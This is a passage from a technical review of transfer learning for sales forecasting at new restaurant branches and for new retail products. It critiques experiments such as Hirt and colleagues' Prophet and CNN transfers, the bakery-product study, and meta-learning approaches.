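| Branch 5 (β) | 1,966.4 | 1,164.8 | 999.6 | 225.5 | – | 108.2 |
| Branch 6 (β) | 1,005.6 | 576.0 | 493.7 | 76.9 | 37.1 | – |

The median of the 30 errors is 89%. Thirteen exceed 100%, the error from forecasting zero sales every day, including all five for models transferred to branch 5. Only the two transfers between branches 2 and 3, one in each direction, beat the seasonal naive baseline.

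Hirt and colleagues base their own comparison on the best source for each target, which they picked after seeing the 2017 results.

| Target | Seasonal naive | Own model, one year | Own model, all years | Best unchanged transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 9.6 | 41.0 |
| Branch 2 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 16.8 |
| Branch 3 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| Branch 4 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
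| Branch 5 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 108.2 |
| Branch 6 | 29.8 | 52.4 | 24.7 | 37.1 |

On this comparison, transfer beats the baseline at two of the six branches, the one-year own model at three and the full own model at one. The paper acknowledges that nobody could have identified the best source in advance. Picking a source at random for each branch would have beaten the baseline at 0.4 of the six branches on average, and picking at random within the same chain would have beaten it at one.

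In nearly half of the cases, the forecasts did worse than a forecast of zero. That is a serious failure, unlike doing worse than a baseline that uses the target's own history.

### Most of the errors look like errors of level

Hirt and colleagues leave the reasons for these differences to future work. Judging from their figures, one reason is probably that the branches sold very different amounts, although the paper does not draw this inference.

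If a source sells *r* times as much as the target and everything else is equal, the error is |*r* − 1|. The 1,966% error from branch 1 to branch 5 would then mean that branch 1 sells about 21 times as much. In the opposite direction, a model from branch 5 missed branch 1's sales by 94.3%, so it forecast only 5.7% of actual sales, which implies a ratio of about 17. If the large errors had another cause, such as mismatched weekdays, we would not expect the two estimates to agree even roughly.

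| Branches | Error, larger to smaller | Implied ratio | Error, smaller to larger | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1,966% | 20.7 | 94.3% | 17.4 |
| 1 and 6 | 1,006% | 11.1 | 90.1% | 10.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 466% | 5.7 | 84.3% | 6.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 246% | 3.5 | 67.3% | 3.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 31% | 1.3 | 16.8% | 1.2 |

The ratios should also be consistent across branches. If branch 1 sells 5.7 times as much as branch 4, and branch 4 sells 3.3 times as much as branch 5, then branch 1 should sell about 18 times as much as branch 5, and it roughly does. A least-squares fit of a single level for each branch, with branch 1 set to 100, gives 55 for branch 2, 48 for branch 3, 17 for branch 4, 5 for branch 5 and 9 for branch 6. These six levels reproduce 26 of the 30 errors to within a fifth of their size. In the other four cases, the two branches' fitted levels are less than a factor of two apart,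 and the reported error is larger than level alone would produce. Differences in shape would be expected to have this effect, because they matter more when the levels are close.

The fit is strong for so crude a model, but it is indirect evidence. The paper discloses only normalised sales, for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the fitted levels against the real ones. The calculation also assumes that every model transferred from a smaller branch to a larger one forecast too little, which is plausible but unreported. Branch 5's apparent Sunday closure could have inflated the errors in forecasts for that branch, if a few late corrections left tiny sales figures on closed days. But the closure could not explain the error when branch 5's model forecast branch 1's sales. Even if that model forecast zero sales every Sunday, the other six days would still imply that branch 1 sells about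 15 times as much as branch 5.

On this reading, the two transfers that beat the baseline were between the two branches with the closest levels. The median error is 57% within a chain and 148% between chains, but belonging to the same chain may have mattered less than it seems, because the smallest branch of chain α has nearly three times the fitted level of the largest in chain β. There are too few branches to separate the effect of a shared menu from that of a similar size.

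The logarithms of the fitted levels have a standard deviation of 0.49 within chains, close to the 0.5 in the previous section's examples. This estimate is very rough because each chain has only three branches.

### What rescaling might have achieved

In Prophet, rescaling a transferred forecast to the target's level means changing only the offset *m*. Hirt and colleagues did not test this, although they had all the data they needed. It would have taken little extra work to multiply each source model's forecasts by the ratio of the target's average 2016 sales to the source's and recompute the errors.

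That test would isolate the shape. A second test could replace the target's actual average with an estimate based on facts known before opening, such as the number of tables. The paper mentions location and the number of tables as possible signs of whether a transfer will work, but they may be more useful for estimating the level.

Branches 2 and 3 already have similar levels, so the transfers between them hint at the likely result of the first test. These transfers have errors of 16.8% and 31.2%, an average of 24%, compared with averages of 19.6% for the branches' own models with all years of data and 34.4% for the seasonal naive baseline. The shape therefore seems to have transferred well between these two branches over a full year.

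No pair from different chains has levels this close, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether shapes transfer between chains. Rescaling would probably help less between chains. A model trained on branch 1 would predict a Saturday peak at branch 4, where Saturday is a weak day, and no single multiplier can correct that. The trend may also fail to transfer. If the source was growing by 10% a year and the target was not, a forecast with the right level in January would be about 10% too high by December.

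Errors of several hundred per cent also make transfer look more dangerous than it is in practice. A small restaurant's manager would notice a forecast 20 times too high before ordering any food. An error of 40% is harder to spot and may well do more damage.

### What a shared model gives away

Hirt and colleagues argue that companies can share models without sharing data because, for some algorithms, nobody can reconstruct the training data from the model. They give neural networks as an example but do not test the claim. The model they transferred is an additive regression, which they chose partly because people can read its components. One visible parameter holds the sales level, so sharing the model could reveal that level.

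Anyone who receives a trained Prophet model can plot its trend and seasonal curves. The trend shows the source restaurant's average sales and growth for each year, and the seasonal curves show its busy weekdays and months. Individual receipts and daily fluctuations stay private, but a competitor would probably care more about the totals.

Before training a model to share, a restaurant could remove the level by dividing all of its sales by their average. The receiving branch would lose almost nothing, since it has to supply its own level anyway. The restaurant could also flatten the trend, leaving only a set of weekly and yearly factors. These are the part of the model that a new branch can most plausibly use, and they reveal the least about the restaurant's turnover.

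### A year of the target's own sales

The results change when the model can also train on the target's sales. For this test, Hirt and colleagues trained the model on the source's sales up to the end of 2015, continued training on the target's sales from 2016, and again forecast 2017.

| Target | Best adapted model | Average of five adapted models | Own model, one year | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
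| Branch 1 | 18.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| Branch 2 | 13.6 | 37.3 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| Branch 3 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 33.5 | 42.1 |
| Branch 4 | 23.7 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 26.8 |
| Branch 5 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| Branch 6 | 21.7 | 44.9 | 52.4 | 29.8 |

With the best source, the error ranged from 13.6% to 23.7%. It was lower than the errors of the baseline and the one-year own model at every branch, and lower than that of the full own model at three branches. Adaptation reduced the error in 29 of the 30 transfers, and the largest error fell from 1,966% to 71%.

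The best source was again chosen in hindsight. Over all 30 pairs, 12 adapted models beat the baseline, and 12 beat the model trained only on the target's 2016 sales. The other 18 did worse than that target-only model, which is called negative transfer. The adapted models had an average error of 41%, compared with 34% for the target-only models and 30% for the baseline. So even with a year of target data, transferring from a randomly chosen branch increased the error on average.

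The adapted models also support the level explanation. The paper plots the components of a model trained on branch 1 and then adapted to branch 4. Its trend falls in 2016, when the smaller branch's sales replace the larger one's, and its largest changes of slope are in the same period. Prophet's trend is continuous, so it has to slope down rather than drop in one step, and any slope left at the end of 2016 continues into the forecast. This may be why models from branches 1 and 3 still missed chain β's sales by 58% to 71% after adaptation.

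This explanation is incomplete. Branch 2 has nearly the same fitted level as branch 3, yet its adapted models missed the sales of chain β by only 24% to 28%. Branch 2 was a good source for all five other branches, and its models beat the baseline at each. Its record is a year longer than branch 3's, but branch 1's is longer still and branch 1 did poorly. The published figures don't explain the difference.

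The weekly pattern seems to have adapted less fully than the trend. The adapted model for branch 4 predicts higher sales on Saturday, which is a slow day there but a busy one at branch 1, the source. The higher Saturday sales therefore look more like a leftover from branch 1 than a sign that adaptation worked as intended, which is how Hirt and colleagues interpret them.

### How much the experiment supports

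Hirt and colleagues conclude that a zero-shot prediction based on transfer "can be feasible". This is correct if it means that such a prediction can sometimes work. A model that had received no sales data from branch 2 forecast that branch's whole year with an error of 16.8%, and this forecast would have been very useful to a manager planning an opening.

The experiment provides little evidence for broader conclusions. Both successes come from the same two branches, so they are closer to one observation than to two. The 30 errors come from only six trained models and six test series, and all six series cover 2017. If that year was unusual, it distorted every comparison.

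Testing only on 2017 also leaves a lot of room for luck. Branch 2's own model, trained on four years of its sales, had an error of 24.7%, and the model trained on three years of branch 3's sales did better. The trend learned from branch 2 was probably wrong for 2017, while the one from branch 3 happened to point the right way. Branch 3's records are unlikely to contain more information about branch 2 than branch 2's own. The paper suggests that the 9.6% error of branch 1's own model could be a "lucky shot". Testing on 2016 as well, with models trained on data up to 2015, would have given some idea of how stable the rankings are. The paper does vary the horizon, and at six months the best source beats the baseline at half of the branches, but those months are also in 2017.

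The study also does not compare its forecasts with a baseline that a planner could have used before an opening, such as a sibling restaurant's sales scaled by the number of seats. That comparison matters most to a chain. The target restaurants were in at least their fourth year, so the test did not include the opening rush or slow start that a new branch may have.

The experiment supports transfer between two sibling branches of similar size, but it does not establish how well transfer would generally work for the next branch a chain opens.

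### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest studies either forecast a restaurant's sales from its own history or give the model recent sales from the stores left out of training.

Arab and Benitez (2025), in *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models*, forecast hourly sales for the next 14 days at four German restaurants, each from a different chain and with two years of sales history. Prophet did worse than both the gradient-boosted trees and the pretrained models. Chronos-Bolt, one of the pretrained models, matched the trees at three of the four restaurants without being trained on the restaurants' data. A repeat of the 2020 experiment could therefore probably start with a better method than Prophet.

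Better methods may not change the result much, though. In *A Comparative Study of Foundation Models and Classical Methods*, Della Mura (2026) forecast next-day sales of 48 products at the main branch of an Austrian bakery. The best pretrained model had a WAPE of 24%, compared with 25% for the median of the past four weeks and 27% for Prophet. Adding weather and holidays, as Hirt and colleagues had suggested for their own forecasts, did not make Prophet more accurate overall. Gains of a few percentage points are small compared with the error from a forecast level that is two or three times too high.

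The most similar test with stores left out of training is much larger. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, used public sales data from four retailers and withheld a fifth of the stores. They compared LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, with a neural network that summarises each item's recent history and then forecasts one period at a time using the planned prices and promotions. They measured a scaled error related to MASE. The network's errors were about 0.6 to 0.9, and its error on the withheld stores was only 0.001 to 0.022 higher than when it trained on all stores. LightGBM's error increased by 0.017 to 0.205.

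Both models received the withheld stores' recent sales as input when forecasting, so these were not zero-history forecasts. The network's total forecasts for the withheld stores came within 5% of actual sales on all five data sets tested.

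## Choosing the source before the first sale

In the restaurant experiment, the researchers found the best source for each branch by testing all five candidates on that branch's 2017 sales. A planner about to open a branch has the same candidates but no sales to test them on. The lowest of the five errors is also partly luck, because one source would come out ahead by chance even if all five were equally good.

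A planner can test a rule for choosing a source in advance, such as "take the existing branch closest in floor area". The chain can hide each branch's sales in turn, use the rule to pick a source from the other branches, forecast the hidden sales from that source, and average the errors. But six branches give only six errors, so a chain that tries twenty rules and keeps the best one is relying on luck.

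### Indicators with and without target sales

A rule for choosing a source needs an indicator, a measurable fact that suggests which source will work. Many indicators researchers have studied require sales from the target.

| Indicator | What it requires | Usable before the first sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Same chain, city or product category | Attributes of both | Yes |
| Similar price | The planned price | Yes |
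| Share of promotions in the source data | Source records and the target's promotion plan | Yes |
| Variety within the source data | Source sales only | Yes |
| Similar average sales | Target sales, or an estimate of them | Only as an estimate |
| Divergence between the two sales records | Target sales | No |
| Similarity of the two trained networks | Target sales | No |
| Error on a small test sample | Target sales | No |

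The divergence in the table compares sales, not just inputs as in the domain adaptation bound, so a planner cannot compute it before an opening. General-purpose measures of transferability have the same limitation. According to *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025), they usually measure how closely a model's internal features relate to the labels, which in forecasting are the future values.

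### 1,950 transfers between six restaurants

In their companion study of the six restaurants, Hirt and colleagues replaced Prophet with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a series to detect patterns. The network forecasts the next week's daily sales from the previous week's daily sales and the date. They trained one network per branch on data up to 2016, then retrained it on a second branch, a third, and so on through all six. The possible orders of branches give 1,950 transfers, 30 of which are first transfers. The test year was again 2017.

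The table shows how much each first transfer reduced the error, as a percentage of the error of the target's own network. A minus sign means the transfer made the forecast worse.

| Target | Own network's MAPE | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 (α) | 9.6 | – | −2.8 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +3.7 | +4.3 |
| Branch 2 (α) | 13.3 | +1.3 | – | +5.9 | −0.4 | −3.1 | +3.1 |
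| Branch 3 (α) | 13.9 | −9.3 | +0.7 | – | −15.6 | −8.0 | −7.7 |
| Branch 4 (β) | 11.9 | +6.3 | +10.4 | +5.7 | – | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| Branch 5 (β) | 23.0 | −10.9 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −11.3 | – | −7.9 |
| Branch 6 (β) | 13.3 | −1.2 | −5.3 | +1.4 | +3.3 | +1.1 | – |

Sixteen of the 30 transfers helped, and the other 14 are cases of negative transfer. The average transfer increased the error by about 1%.

The result depended much more on the target than on the source. Every source helped branch 4 and none helped branch 5, and differences between targets account for about 77% of the variance in the table. A planner cannot choose the target, so choosing a good source can improve the result only a little. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because each row compares all five transfers with the same network trained on the target's own data. If that network happened to do well in 2017, all five sources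 look bad.

Chain and city were the two indicators a planner would have known in advance, and choosing a source by either did no better than chance here. Each branch has two possible sources in its own chain and three in the other. On average, sources from the same chain did better than those from the other chain at three of the six branches and worse at the other three. Branches 1, 2 and 4 share a city, and sources from that city did better at only one of them.

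Longer transfer paths seem to help more, but the best result at each step is picked from a growing number of attempts, rising from five for the first transfer to 120 for the fifth for each branch. Even the best of those 120 reduced the average error only from 14.2% to 13.0%. A network that has passed through six branches has also had far more training than the target branch's own network, and the study includes no comparison in which the target's own network was trained for equally long.

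### Which way the correlations point

Hirt and colleagues then tested whether they could have predicted the gain from a transfer. They measured the divergence between two branches' data, which is zero when the distributions are identical. They also measured it after compressing the data with three standard methods, because owners may refuse to share raw data. Finally, they measured how similarly the neurons in pairs of networks responded to the target's sales from 2017, the same year they used to test the forecasts.

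The reported rank correlations compare the order of two lists on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with the transfer gain was −0.43 for divergence in the raw data and −0.31, −0.24 and +0.07 for the compressed versions. For network similarity it was −0.22.

The minus signs are ambiguous. The paper's equation defines the gain as the transferred network's error minus the error of the target's own network, so a positive value means a worse forecast, but its results table marks improvements with a plus.

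| A positive value means | Average over 1,950 transfers (+0.009) | Correlation with divergence (−0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| A worse forecast, as in the equation | Transfer hurts slightly | Sources that differ more work better |
| A better forecast, as in the results table | Transfer helps slightly | Sources that differ less work better |

Hirt and colleagues conclude that transfer helps on average and that networks benefit from more divergent data. The first conclusion matches the bottom row and the second matches the top row, so they cannot both be right if both tests used the same variable. They also treat the minus signs for network similarity and divergence as agreeing. But one indicator measures likeness and the other measures difference, so the two results favour opposite kinds of source under either convention.

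The reported p-values, most of them below 0.0001, are also too optimistic. They were calculated as if the 1,950 transfers were independent, but six branches form only 15 pairs. Divergence between two branches is also the same in both directions, while the effect of a transfer can differ. Moving a network from branch 3 to branch 4 reduced the error by 5.7%, but moving one from 4 to 3 increased it by 15.6%. It is safe to conclude that differences between the branches' data had some association with the effect of retraining. Whether a planner should prefer a similar or a different source remains open.

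### A new bakery product in 99 stores

Karb, Kühl and colleagues (2020), in *A Network-Based Transfer Learning Approach to Improve Sales Forecasting of New Products*, looked for indicators in information that a retailer already has. They studied a bakery product that an Austrian food retailer had just introduced in 99 stores, using hourly sales from its first 17 weeks. The candidate sources were 14 products from the same subgroup, each on sale for at least two years.

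They trained a network with three hidden layers on each source product. Its 26 inputs included the date, price, promotions, store, holidays and recent average sales. They then copied the network, continued training it on the new product's sales so far, and forecast the following week. They repeated this for every week from the third to the seventeenth, in three versions:

- All layers could change, so the source only supplied the starting weights.
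- The first layer stayed frozen, meaning that its weights could not change.
- The first two layers stayed frozen.

The comparisons were a network trained only on the new product and a moving average of the past two weeks.

Transfer helped most in weeks 3 and 4 and again in weeks 6 and 7, when the product was on promotion for the first time. Some of this advantage arose because the network without transfer did worse than the moving average in those four weeks. Most of the transferred networks beat the moving average too, but by a smaller margin. The advantage faded as data on the new product accumulated. In week 8 only one transferred network beat the network without transfer, and transfer helped much less during the second promotion, in week 12, than during the first. Simulations in *Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning* (2025) also show that borrowing from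 other series matters most when the target series is short.

Freezing one layer worked best until week 12; after that, letting all layers change worked better. Freezing two layers was clearly worse, especially in later weeks. So the first layer seems to have learned something general, such as how promotions affect sales, while the later layers were more specific to the source product.

The table shows the new product and the sources with the most distinctive results. The new product's figures come from its first two weeks.

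| Product | Price (€) | Mean hourly sales | Standard deviation | Share of promotion data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 0.59 | 3.13 | 2.44 | 0% | – |
| Source 1 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 1.88 | 1% | Negative transfer |
| Source 2 | 0.79 | 3.80 | 3.47 | 2% | Negative transfer |
| Source 3 | 0.59 | 4.24 | 3.28 | 4% | Best in promotion weeks with two layers frozen |
| Source 4 | 0.55 | 4.66 | 3.67 | 2% | Best in normal weeks, poor in promotion weeks |
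| Source 6 | 0.55 | 5.70 | 4.56 | 4% | Best overall |
| Source 14 | 0.59 | 7.46 | 5.62 | 5% | Best in promotion weeks with no layer frozen |

A similar price was the best single indicator. The five sources priced at €0.55 to €0.59 did well as a group but did not always beat the others. The share of promotion data also helped predict results in promotion weeks. The three sources with the lowest shares did worst in those weeks, but the two with the highest share, 9%, had very different results. A retailer knows its prices and promotion plans before a launch, so it could use both indicators for a product with no sales.

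Karb and colleagues suggest that sources 1 and 2 failed because their sales varied too little for the network to learn from. This fits source 1 but not source 2, whose sales varied more than those of source 3, a good source. Price may be a better explanation. A network trained almost entirely on a price of €0.99 could respond to €0.59 as it would to a deep discount and forecast a surge in sales.

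Sources 1 and 2 caused negative transfer even though they were the two products closest to the new one in average sales. But these networks were retrained on the new product's own sales, which let them correct the sales level. That correction is impossible before the first sale. Source 14 sold 2.4 times as much per hour as the new product, so if nothing else differed, its unchanged model would forecast 138% too much. A source that is excellent after retraining can be very bad without it, and the reverse may also be true.

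The study covers one new product, and price emerged as a possible indicator only after the results were known. The retailer could have tested the idea by treating each of the 14 established products as new in turn.

### Measures of similarity between data sets

Researchers studying source selection have recently looked mostly for better ways to compare sales or other series directly. In *TSDS-Toolbox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten measures of the distance between data sets on 25 collections of series from areas such as traffic, electricity and tourism. They fine-tuned a pretrained forecasting model on one data set, applied it to another without training it on the second, and checked whether error rose with distance. No measure was best in every case. Match-and-Deform, which stretches series in time to line them up, had a correlation of 0.62 with one model's error but only 0.21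 with another's.

In *DISC*, the same researchers (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then combined the measures into one score, using weights learned from past transfers. On 14 held-out data sets, the score's average correlation with the error was 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the best single measure applied to all of them.

This does not show that a planner can use the score to choose a source. A planner has to rank sources for one target, but each correlation keeps the source fixed and ranks the targets, some of which are hard to forecast with any model. The paper says it is not a direct test of source selection. It also computes its distances from samples of the target series, which a new store does not have.

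Choosing a source is easier once a store has some sales. *When to Transfer* (2025) presents a method for choosing which source to borrow from and how much in linear models, and it controls negative transfer by checking the gain on a small sample of target data. Before the first sale, there is no such sample. There is also no model trained only on the target to compare against, so negative transfer has to mean doing worse than what the planner would otherwise have used, such as the average of comparable stores or products.

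### One source or several

A planner who cannot tell which source is best can average several. In the earlier model of sales levels, with *σ* = 0.5, using the level of one randomly chosen store gives an expected error of 67%. Averaging the logarithms of five stores' levels reduces the error to 48%, and adding more stores cannot reduce it below 43%. An indicator that picks a single store therefore has to do much better than random choice to beat the average of five.

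The bakery study supports averaging the forecasts of several source networks. Karb and colleagues tested this with different groups of sources, and every group did better on average than the network without transfer. This included the group of all 14, which contained both products that had caused negative transfer, so averaging seems to reduce the damage from a bad source. The best group was the five products with a similar price, which also beat every single source. This is weaker evidence for the price rule, and not independent, because the researchers had already seen these five do well individually in the same weeks.

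Averaging does not help when all the sources are wrong in the same way. *The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success* (Ehrig, Sonnleitner and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of neural networks, each trained on one of five public data sets and applied without further training to weekly product sales at two wholesalers. The networks took 25 weeks of each product's past sales as input and used the average of those weeks to set the scale. The errors below are relative to those of a naive forecast on past data, so lower is better.

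| Model | Wholesaler 1 | Wholesaler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Walmart sales | 2.93 | 1.09 |
| Trained on mixed economic series | 3.49 | 0.77 |
| Trained on electricity use | 5.93 | 1.31 |
| Trained on cash withdrawals | 4.36 | 1.25 |
| Trained on exchange rates | 4.53 | 1.08 |
| The five models combined | 4.20 | 1.08 |
| One model trained on all five data sets | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Network trained on the wholesaler's own data | 1.74 | 1.19 |
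| Exponential smoothing, a classical method | 0.60 | 0.79 |

At wholesaler 1, all five models and their combination did badly, while a single model trained on all the data did far better. Walmart sales make up about 90% of that data. Adding the other 10%, none of it from retail, seems to have reduced the error from 2.93 to 0.81. Such a large effect from so little data may be partly a quirk of training, and the difference was much smaller at wholesaler 2.

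Ehrig and colleagues found no consistent link between forecast accuracy and how similar the source was to the target. Sources with more varied series tended to give more accurate forecasts for all five targets, but the trend was statistically significant for only one, wholesaler 2. Variety is still an interesting indicator because a planner can measure it without any sales data from the target.

Adding data from elsewhere can also make forecasts worse. Iyer and Dabbeeru took models already trained on a grocery category or a retailer and added data from other categories and retailers. The error fell by at most 0.003 on any of the nine data sets, but it rose by as much as 0.143 for the neural network, on soft drinks, and 0.215 for LightGBM, on painkillers. *DELPHYNE* (2025) reports similar negative transfer from adding financial series to the training data of a model meant for other areas.

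These results are compatible because the wholesalers' forecasts came from models with no close source, so more varied training data could improve them a lot, whereas the grocery models already had years of sales from the right category. A chain with several branches is closer to the grocery case. It should probably start with data from its own stores and use outside data only when it has very few stores.

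A plain average of forecasts gives more weight to larger branches. If one branch sells 400 meals a day and another 150, the average takes 73% of its weekday pattern from the larger branch. Dividing each branch's sales by their mean before averaging gives the two patterns equal weight, though the planner still has to estimate the new branch's average daily sales separately.

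## Experiments that hide the history of known series

With only six restaurants, the result can depend on one lucky pair of branches. Public retail data sets contain thousands of series, so researchers can treat hundreds of them as new at once. Researchers often use three of these data sets. M5 has daily Walmart sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, Favorita has daily sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, and Rossmann has about two and a half years of daily sales from 1,115 German drugstores.

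### Making an old product look new

The researcher divides the series into two groups and trains a model on the first. For the second group, the model receives only what a planner would have before a launch: attributes, planned prices and promotions, and the calendar. The researcher then compares the model's forecasts with the actual sales.

The forecast period should also start after the training data end. If the training data include other products' sales during the forecast period, the model can learn the effect of a snowstorm that no planner could have foreseen. Janssens and colleagues avoid this in their test on M5, where the training series end on 1 February 2016 and the scored forecasts run from 29 March to 25 April.

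With this design, every method forecasts the same products on the same days. Researchers can also restore the hidden sales a few weeks at a time and measure how much the error falls.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they test forecasts on established products. If a product has five years of sales, the retailer chose to keep it, and its sales have usually settled. New products include some that will fail, and sales of any new product can rise or fall quickly in the first weeks. A retailer may also have set the recorded price after learning how well the product sold, whereas a launch price is partly a guess. These differences probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they would be for real launches.

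Favorita's training data leave out days with zero sales, so a product that never appears at a store may have sold nothing there or may not have been in stock. *Sales forecasting using WaveNet within the framework of the Kaggle competition* (2018), which describes an entry in a public forecasting contest, forecasts zero sales for every such pair of product and store. That forecast is useless to a store that is about to stock the product, though it may be sensible for a contest.

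### What a global model uses in place of past sales

Two older works list the ability to forecast new series as an advantage of global models. *A multi-series framework for demand forecasts in E-commerce* (2019) makes this claim about a model of 99,305 products at the online retailer Cdiscount. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), a survey, explains that a model that has learned seasonal patterns across the whole data set can apply them to a new item. If other ice creams peak in July, a new one probably will too, but this doesn't tell us how much of it will sell.

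The fixed inputs have to supply the level of a new series. Many models use a label that identifies each store or product as a fixed input, but this label cannot supply the level for a new one. In *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (2016), a neural network learns ten numbers during training to represent each Rossmann store. Those numbers can record whatever sets the store apart, including how much it sells. The network has learned no such numbers for a store outside the training data.

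Iyer and Dabbeeru measured how much relying on labels increases forecast error. Besides withholding stores, they withheld a fifth of the products from training, though the models still received those products' recent sales as input. LightGBM's scaled error rose by as much as 0.311, and in the worst case it forecast only two-thirds of actual sales. Without the product label, the error rose by at most 0.061. A model meant for new stores or products should therefore rely on attributes that they share with existing ones, such as floor area, region or category.

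Hiding a series' history also leaves the model's window of recent sales empty. Some models accept an empty window, but others need numbers. Researchers often fill it with zeros, which also describe a product that nobody buys. In *TopoPrimer*, Zetlin, Moharreri and Safi (2026) gave networks 52 weeks of zeros for 40,324 series of new items in Apple's internal data. One network, a plain transformer, had a mean absolute error of 1.887 at launch and 1.535 once it had three weeks of sales. Adding a numerical summary of how existing items' sales move together reduced the launch error to 1.375. The researchers did not compare these results with the average of similar items, so a much simpler method might have achieved part of that gain.

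Finally, the forecast has to be on the right scale. Global models often divide each series by its own average before training and multiply the forecast by that average afterwards. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on the winning entry in the VN2 forecasting competition, calculates the scale from about a year of sales and uses a running average while the record is shorter. For a new product, it suggests starting from a typical scale for the product or store. Alternatively, the model can be trained on unscaled data to predict the level of sales from the attributes.

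### A worked example

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines a recurrent layer with attention, can run without past sales of the product it is forecasting. For example, a model trained on Walmart products could forecast four weeks of sales for a new snack.

1. The network turns the snack's department and category into vectors, which set the starting state of the recurrent layer. For an established product, the recurrent layer would then update this state using past sales.
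2. The recurrent layer works through the 28 days in order. For each day it receives the weekday, the month, the planned price and any holiday.
3. The attention layer combines information from different days. With no past, it has only the days of the forecast period to combine.
4. For each day, the network produces nine quantiles, from the value that sales should stay below 10% of the time to the value they should stay below 90% of the time.

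If the network was trained on log(1 + sales), the last step is to reverse the logarithm. For example, if the median is 2.40 for Tuesday and 2.77 for Saturday, the forecasts are e^2.40 − 1, or 10 units, and e^2.77 − 1, or 15 units. If Tuesday's 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.69 and 4.11, the range is 1 to 60 units. Most of that range would come from not knowing the snack's overall sales level, since snacks with the same recorded attributes can sell very different amounts. The ratio of Saturday to Tuesday sales may still be about right at any level in the range.

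Four weeks later the network can use the snack's own sales. If the snack has been selling 40 units a day, the recurrent layer receives those figures before it processes the next 28 days, so the forecast should rise and its range narrow.

### Training a model to learn from a short history

Janssens and colleagues used this network to test meta-learning, which trains the starting weights so that a few updates can adapt them to a new series. Ordinary training instead minimizes the average forecast error on the training series.

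Their method, TMAML, creates practice tasks from established series. For a product with two windows of history, each 28 days long, a task covers three consecutive windows. A copy of the network forecasts the second window from the first and takes ten small training steps to reduce its error. The adapted copy then forecasts the third window from the first two, and its error determines how the original weights change. For a batch of *B* tasks, the two updates are

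$$\theta_i' \leftarrow \theta_i' - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta_i') \quad\text{(ten times, starting from } \theta\text{)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

Here *θ* stands for the original weights, *θᵢ′* for the copy adapted to series *i*, and *α* and *β* for the step sizes. The support loss is the error on the second window, and the query loss is the error on the third. The method saves computation by treating the ten steps as fixed when it updates the original weights.

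The retail tests used products at one Favorita store and products in M5 with sales summed over California. In each, the network trained on only 50 products, to imitate a shortage of data, and forecast another 1,000. The score was the weighted quantile loss, which equals WAPE when the forecast is a single median. At other quantiles, it penalises forecasts that are too low and too high unequally. At the 90% quantile, the penalty is nine times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount.

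The naive baseline pools all the training products' sales when the product being forecast has no history, and uses only that product's own sales once it has some. The table compares TMAML with this baseline and with ordinary training of the same network.

| Windows of history | Favorita: against ordinary training | Favorita: against naive | M5: against ordinary training | M5: against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
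| 0 | Better | Tie | Better | 7.4% better |
| 1 | Better | Worse | Tie | Tie |
| 2 | Better | Worse | Better | Tie |
| 3 | Better | Worse | Better | 1.3% better |

On Favorita, TMAML's error was 25% to 41% lower than with ordinary training. But with no history to adapt to, the ten adaptation steps are skipped, and both versions of the network learn the same task from the same windows. They still differed in batch size, in how they sampled products and, on Favorita, in learning rate, so the advantage at zero windows probably comes from these settings rather than from meta-learning. Janssens and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

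The comparison with the naive baseline matters more to a planner. Before any sales, the network was only 7.4% better than the baseline on M5 and no better on Favorita, even though it also used the weekday, the holidays, the product's category and either its price or its promotions. The small training set is a likely reason, since 50 products across M5's seven departments is only about seven per department. The study does not include a department average, which would have been a more demanding baseline.

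Once a Favorita product had 28 days of sales, repeating the quantiles of those sales was more accurate than TMAML, which used the same sales and the calendar. Janssens and colleagues suggest that the lack of scaling contributed, because the network had to learn each product's level and pattern at the same time. TMAML did give more reliable ranges there. The average gap between the nominal and actual share of sales below each quantile was 0.065 with one window and 0.024 with three.

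### Forecasts from a product description

Arunkumar and colleagues use richer attributes. RAID, their method of averaging similar products' patterns and estimating the level separately, finds the similar products from text. A multilingual language model, BGE-M3, converts each product's category, brand, title and description into 1,024 numbers. RAID then selects the 20 existing products whose numbers are most similar to those of the new one. The weight on product *j* is

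$$w_j = \frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{20} e^{c_l/\tau}}$$

where *c* is the similarity, at most 1, and *τ* is a number learned in training. At its starting value of *τ* = 1, a product with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 1.35 times the weight of one with 0.6, so the result is close to a plain average of 20 comparables. After RAID has scaled this average to the estimated level, a diffusion model, which generates values by gradually removing noise, adds a correction and a range of likely outcomes.

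Seven of the nine test sets come from retail or e-commerce, and all seven test new products rather than new stores. The other two cover Wikipedia traffic and demand for jobs. Arunkumar and colleagues call the Amazon data "Amazon Reviews" in one place, so the weekly volumes in the three Amazon sets may be counts of reviews rather than sales.

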